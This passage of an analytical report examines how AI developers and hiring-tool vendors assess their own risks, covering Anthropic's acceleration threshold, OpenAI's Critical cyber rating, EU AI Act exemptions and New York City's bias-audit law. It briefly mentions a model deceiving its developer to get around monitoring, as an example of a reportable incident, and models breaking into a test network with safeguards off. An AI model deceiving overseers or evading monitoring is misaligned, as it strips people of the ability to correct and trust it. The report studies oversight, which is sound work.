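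In Anthropic's example, a pace of 1.3 means 17-fold progress a year and a pace of 3 means 729-fold, so the range is wider than it looks. METR's factor of two also doesn't quite match the one in Anthropic's rule, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the rule covers AI capabilities as a whole. The rule also compares the current pace with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2025, METR's baseline was too fast for that comparison and its factor may be too low.

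Outsiders can check little of how frontier AI developers apply their own risk thresholds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the company need only "observe or expect" a doubling for the rule to apply. Zinner points out that the declaration is compatible with the previous day's judgement on Mythos 5.2, since the judgement concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the company's research as a whole.

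Counting expectations makes sense for a threshold meant to give early warning, because by the time test scores show a faster trend, the research behind it is already finished. But forecasts are harder to check than test scores, and Anthropic does not identify the future models in the filing or state how much acceleration it expects. The rule already included the word "expect" in August, when the company's central estimate was just below two. Outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence changed by November or Anthropic began giving its forecasts more weight.

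Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its plans for this stage include ambitious security projects, regular tests of how its models behave, and logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for threats. Anthropic has promised to delay a "highly capable" model only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and lacks a strong case that the risk is contained, or if all the competitors with such models have stronger protections. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic does not think its newest released model has crossed that threshold, so it is unclear whether the declaration triggers even these promises.

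### Google DeepMind's opposite finding

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

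Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, seemed to disagree a few weeks later. In an interview that The News International covered in late November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements can be true. AI might do much of the work while the overall pace stays the same, for example because improvements are getting harder to find. Anthropic considered this case when it revised its rule in July and decided that it would not count as crossing the threshold. Kavukcuoglu may also have been referring to newer models than the October report covered. Neither statement is precise enough to show that Kavukcuoglu's company applied its threshold wrongly.

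Google DeepMind's 2025 wording on acceleration covers only what has already happened, so even with the same data and forecasts as Anthropic, the company could still report that it had not reached its threshold. The two companies may also be progressing at different speeds. Working out how much of the gap between them this explains would require measuring both against the same baseline, and METR's study covered only Anthropic.

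### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It relied on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. When it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it stated that the model did meet the Critical threshold, and it later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

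OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that "Critical" means the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even when many of the targets are well defended and no person directs it step by step. OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model, and had planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions first. "Critical" therefore determines which safeguards a model needs and does not mean that the model is too dangerous to sell.

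The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided an outside check on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that both models took over the institute's most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. Nobody had planted a way in, and both models did original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

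All three models faced the same network, so the difference in results very probably reflects a difference in ability. The institute concluded that its findings support OpenAI's rating. But the conditions favoured the attacker because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Results from a single network also cannot show that a model could break into "many" well-protected systems. Nor does the test show whether the safeguards would stop a real attacker, which matters more to the public than the rating does.

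Such a check cannot show whether Claude Mythos 5.2 would count as Critical, because Anthropic's main policy has no equivalent label. A reader who found one Critical cyber rating at OpenAI and none at Anthropic could easily attribute the difference to the models when it comes from the companies' rules.

### Anthropic's biology judgements

Anthropic has repeatedly placed its strongest models between its two biology thresholds, with growing doubt. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known weapons but had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones, and called this much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It released Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. In November it also placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold.

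These verdicts are at least consistent with one another, and they were reached under the same rule, since Anthropic last revised the wording of the higher threshold in May, before it released any of the three.

The evidence is difficult to assess from outside. MCNAIR reviewed the public material on Mythos 5.1 and noted that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a great deal of human work. The newest automated test it could find for the higher threshold was an RNA sequence design task that Anthropic introduced in May. Tests of this kind can show that a model is good at one step, but the threshold depends on whether the model could replace a leading specialist through the whole process, from design to release, and nobody can safely test that directly. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would predict a sudden jump in ability.

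OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have handled uncertainty differently. OpenAI announced in August that it "cannot rule out" the upper cyber threshold and prepared stronger protections. Anthropic was uncertain about its upper biology threshold and kept its existing safeguards. The two cases involve different dangers, and Anthropic may have been less uncertain than OpenAI. Still, a company that acts when it cannot rule out a danger will act earlier than one that waits until the danger seems more likely than not, even if their thresholds are worded identically, so a table of thresholds does not show this difference.

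### What the scorecards measure

SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores developers' safety frameworks. Its criteria are based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly. Its December 2025 AI Safety Index used 35 indicators in six areas, including current harms and information sharing as well as safety frameworks.

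| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 18% | D |

In a larger study in December 2025, SaferAI scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%. Almost none of the companies stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, named a capability level at which they would pause development, or searched systematically for unknown risks.

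The scorecards have the same top two companies but differ on Google DeepMind and Meta, probably because they measure different things. A company can have a weak written policy and still publish more about its models than its rivals.

Both sets of results are also out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have replaced the policies that the scorers read. Anthropic's new policy no longer contains its original promise to pause. More importantly, scorers can learn little about how a company applies a policy from reading its text. METR learned from the private report that "less than two" meant 1.97, which a scorer could not have learned from Anthropic's policy.

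### Should a threshold move?

Anthropic's main reply to critics is that early thresholds were guesses and developers have to revise them as they learn. In 2023 it planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive on its own. A year later it decided that the level of this ability it had first described did not justify those safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. At the same time, it dropped fixed tests because a test written in advance can miss a new danger or indicate danger too soon.

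Some revisions have made the rules easier to apply. In the first version of the 2026 policy, "doubling" could mean either that AI doubled the rate of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Researchers can become twice as productive without doubling progress, for example if they run short of computing power, so two assessors with the same data could have given opposite answers. In April, Anthropic specified that the term meant the rate of progress.

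Other revisions made rules easier to follow. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and designed the tests in one area without the safety buffer its policy called for. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the specific buffer, arguing that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both arguments are reasonable, but Anthropic was relaxing requirements that it had itself failed to meet.

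The timing of the July 2026 revision is awkward too. It took effect a week before the date covered by the August risk report, and it made explicit that a steady or slowing pace would not count as crossing the threshold, however much AI was contributing. Anthropic declared the revised threshold met four months later, so it is less likely that the company was trying to avoid that outcome. But the public cannot easily tell whether the July models would have crossed the threshold under the April wording. Anthropic could resolve this by judging its models under both wordings in the first report after each change, as companies restate the previous year's accounts when they change an accounting method.

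## Who checks an organisation's own assessment

Anthropic wrote the thresholds it applies to its own models. Lawmakers wrote the risk tiers for hiring software, but the vendor usually decides which tier its own product belongs in. Both organisations save work and money if they conclude that the risk is lower, so it matters who reviews their reasoning afterwards and what that reviewer can do about it.

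Because of that saving, Gasiola and colleagues expect companies that assess their own systems to favour a lower tier, if necessary through "risk hacking", which means adjusting their measurements or methods to reach it. They add that regulators may have the opposite interest, because a higher tier lets them scrutinise a system more closely. An outside check could therefore place a system in too high a tier.

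### Telling evasion from confusion

An organisation that assigns too low a risk tier may have made a mistake rather than tried to evade the rules. The volunteers in Hanif and colleagues' experiment had nothing to gain, yet they misclassified about a third of the systems whose tier was obvious. The Dutch auditors found that government bodies had an incentive to choose a low tier, but did not find that any had acted on it.

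Researchers could look for evasion by giving the same product files to providers and to people with no stake in the result. Suppose the outsiders put 10 of 100 high-risk systems in too low a tier, and the providers put 30 there. Providers know their own products better and should make fewer mistakes, so their incentive to choose a lower tier would be the most likely explanation for the extra 20.

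Scores that cluster just on the favourable side of a threshold are another warning sign. If many Canadian departments scored exactly 80% for mitigation, the minimum for a reduced impact score, and hardly any scored 79%, someone should ask why. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, cites research on schools and scientific publishing in which measurements became less reliable near cut-offs that had consequences. A clearer case comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, India, that hired their own environmental auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true emissions were typically higher.

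Patterns like these show that some companies are cheating, but not which ones. To prove that a particular company cheated, a regulator would need documents that contradict each other, such as a brochure that advertises a product as finding the best candidates and a registration that describes it as a filing system.

### The EU: claiming an exemption and losing it

In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council kept a simpler form of the duty to register products that claim the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports that the European Commission had proposed to end registration, and that the EU's data protection bodies had objected that this would undermine accountability and public trust.

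The amendment simplified the form by deleting two of the nine items a provider had to submit: the list of countries where the product is on sale and a short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk. The public can still see the product's purpose and which of the four conditions the provider relies on. A rejected job applicant could learn that a vendor claims its tool does only "preparatory" work, but not how the vendor reached that conclusion. The European Union notes in the preamble that national authorities should be able to request the full assessment. For law enforcement, migration and border control, the entries go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read (Article 49, copy on Springlex, 2024).

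Article 80 of the Act sets out what happens when an authority doubts a claimed exemption:

1. The authority evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines.
2. If it finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements and can set a deadline.
3. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can fine it.
4. If the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system in order to avoid the requirements, the provider faces a fine for that as well.

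The Act therefore treats an honest mistake more leniently than evasion. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for smaller companies. Authorities may use the database to choose which systems to examine.

A national regulator usually checks an organisation's own assessment. But since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office has had sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in very large online platforms. For example, the AI Office would supervise a tool for ranking applicants if OpenAI sold it, but a national regulator would supervise the same tool if a small software house built it on OpenAI's model. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to give it access to the system. A company that refuses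 faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The office must also publish its decisions and name the companies.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can get a provider's documentation through the regulator. That could help an applicant who suspects discrimination but cannot prove it.

However, Article 80 covers only providers that accept their product is on the Act's list of high-risk uses and then claim an exemption. A vendor that decides its product is not on the list registers nothing, so a regulator would have to find the product through a complaint or an advertisement. Even high-risk systems do not always need an outside assessment. The vendor of a hiring tool checks for itself whether the tool meets the requirements, because only some biometric systems on the list can need an outside body.

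None of this has a track record yet, because the classification rules for listed uses do not apply until December 2027. New York City has been running a similar experiment since 2023.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers in the city to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

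The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by people or from other evidence.

Two employers could buy the same ranking software and New York's law might cover only one of them. The law applies if an employer gives the ranking 40% of the weight and an interview and a test 30% each, but it probably does not if all three count equally. In the EU, the software would be high-risk for both employers. In New York, each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and nobody outside the company can see the weights.

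For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. After checking the results, the researchers counted 18 employers with a bias audit and 13 with a notice, of which 11 had both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The researchers give seven possible reasons for an employer's silence, and some of them are lawful, so the study can't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law.

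| Why nobody could find the documents | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
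| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It has posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, because the audit summary must be easy to find |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance". An investigator can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The EU database will have the same problem with vendors that never register.

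The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some were probably right, and 26 replies are too few to represent the other employers. One employer wrote that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid an audit. Another had posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. That employer may have done more than the law required, so self-assessment does not always lead employers to do too little.

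The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent after someone applies, and more employers may have complied than the study found.

### The audits that employers did not post

A New York bias audit compares groups by sex, race and ethnicity. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the *impact ratio* for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law does not require employers to act on a disparity.

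Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors told the researchers that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the 0.8 test. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A tool fails if the ratio for any one group is below 0.8, and the 386 ratios came from 13 different reports, or about 30 each. The nine low ratios could all be in one report or spread over as many as nine. The reports also left out 20% of the ratios, mostly for indigenous groups, because the city's rules let auditors omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

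*Null Compliance* also describes an employer that, before the study began, took down an audit showing low ratios for two groups. The employer may have just stopped using the tool, so the auditors' statements about their clients are stronger evidence.

An employer with a poor audit result has good reason not to post it. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost is under $5,500. Posting the audit could give evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer.

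These employers concealed an audit result, which is different from under-classification because a company that buys an audit has usually accepted that the law applies. But outsiders can't tell a company that hides an audit from one that honestly believes it doesn't need one, so hiding an audit is safe.

### How the city checked

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

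The department relied mostly on complaints. State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. *Null Compliance* found no sign of any complaint by 2024, but this is little evidence of how employers behave, since complaints may never reach the department. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know it rejected them.

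The department checked the published information of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same information and found at least 17 possible breaches. According to DLA Piper, the department had neither followed its own enforcement workbook nor consulted the city's technology office. The department's errors are at least easy to fix, because the information it was checking was public.

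Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department's records were incomplete. The department has agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration would not show how much weight managers give to a score, so the interviews may matter more.

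WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained money, staff and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine. These changes apply to the department as a whole and do not show that it is focusing more on hiring tools.

### Comparing incidents with earlier assessments

Newer state laws add checks on frontier developers. California's SB 53 requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. An incident can count even if nobody is hurt, such as when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. New York State's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with annual revenue over $500 million will have 72 hours to report incidents and can face penalties of up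 to $1 million for a first violation. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to the regulator.

Regulators could use these reports to test developers' earlier risk assessments. They would need a dated copy of each assessment that the developer could not edit. For each incident, they would look up whether the developer had listed the harm, how likely and severe it had expected the harm to be, and which safeguard it had counted on.

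A single incident can expose a harm that nobody listed or a safeguard that did not work. It is weak evidence about whether a probability estimate was right, because a risk with a 1% chance sometimes happens. Regulators need data from many systems to check such estimates. Suppose the providers of 200 systems each put the chance of a serious incident at 1% a year. If they were right, about two systems would have one in a year. If nine did, the providers would clearly have been too optimistic as a group, since the chance of nine or more by luck would be roughly 1 in 4,000.

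This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently. If all nine systems that had incidents used the same model, one hidden flaw in it could explain all of the incidents. The comparison also has to include the 191 systems that had no incident, because nobody can work out a rate without them. It suits hiring or credit tools better than frontier models, because there are too few frontier models and their worst risks are too rare to count this way.

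Incident reports will also miss systems whose providers wrongly claim the EU exemption, because those systems are not officially high-risk and their providers will not file reports on them. The lower tier could then look safe because nobody reports incidents from it. Regulators could correct for this by examining a random sample of exempted systems, much as Hampton wanted inspectors to make a few random visits to low-risk businesses.

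The public will see less than the regulators. California keeps the reports confidential and plans to publish a yearly summary without names, which would not let outsiders compare a developer's incidents with its assessment.

### The dispute over outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Opponents of compulsory audits object that audits are expensive, that auditors depend on their clients, and that there is no agreed standard.

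Cost is a serious objection for small companies but a weak one for the developers that Illinois covers. New York City reduces the cost by letting employers pool their data with others that use the same vendor's tool, provided they contribute their own. However, a pooled result can hide a problem that affects only one employer's applicants. A regulator could also audit a random sample of companies each year. The EU's AI Office can recover its supervision costs from companies that it finds in breach, so those that comply do not pay them.

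Critics worry more about the auditor's dependence on the client, and the factories in Gujarat show why. Duflo and colleagues also tested a remedy there. For a random group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. This is good evidence that the payment system matters, although measuring smoke from a chimney is simpler than judging an AI system.

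New York's experience points to a different weakness. The city does not collect audits centrally and depends on employers to post their own. Auditors say they found the low ratios but their clients kept the results private. Requiring auditors to file every report with the city would have changed that, but changing how they were paid would not.

The objection about standards is the hardest to answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that New York's rules fix the calculation but leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, so neither they nor their auditors can normally inspect the model or its training data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) found problems with the reliability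 of the data and with which groups the audits cover. Both work for the audit company Eticas, which sets its own thresholds and keeps most of them private, so its grades are hard to compare with another firm's.

Supporters of audits can reply that an outsider with good access can be useful even before a standard exists. METR had no agreed method when it reviewed how fast Anthropic was progressing, but its access to the company's private risk report made the review useful. A law that requires an audit without guaranteeing access would probably produce a less useful review.

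A standard also doesn't help if reviewers ignore it. New York City's department already had a workbook for checking employers, but the department found one problem where the state's auditors found 17.
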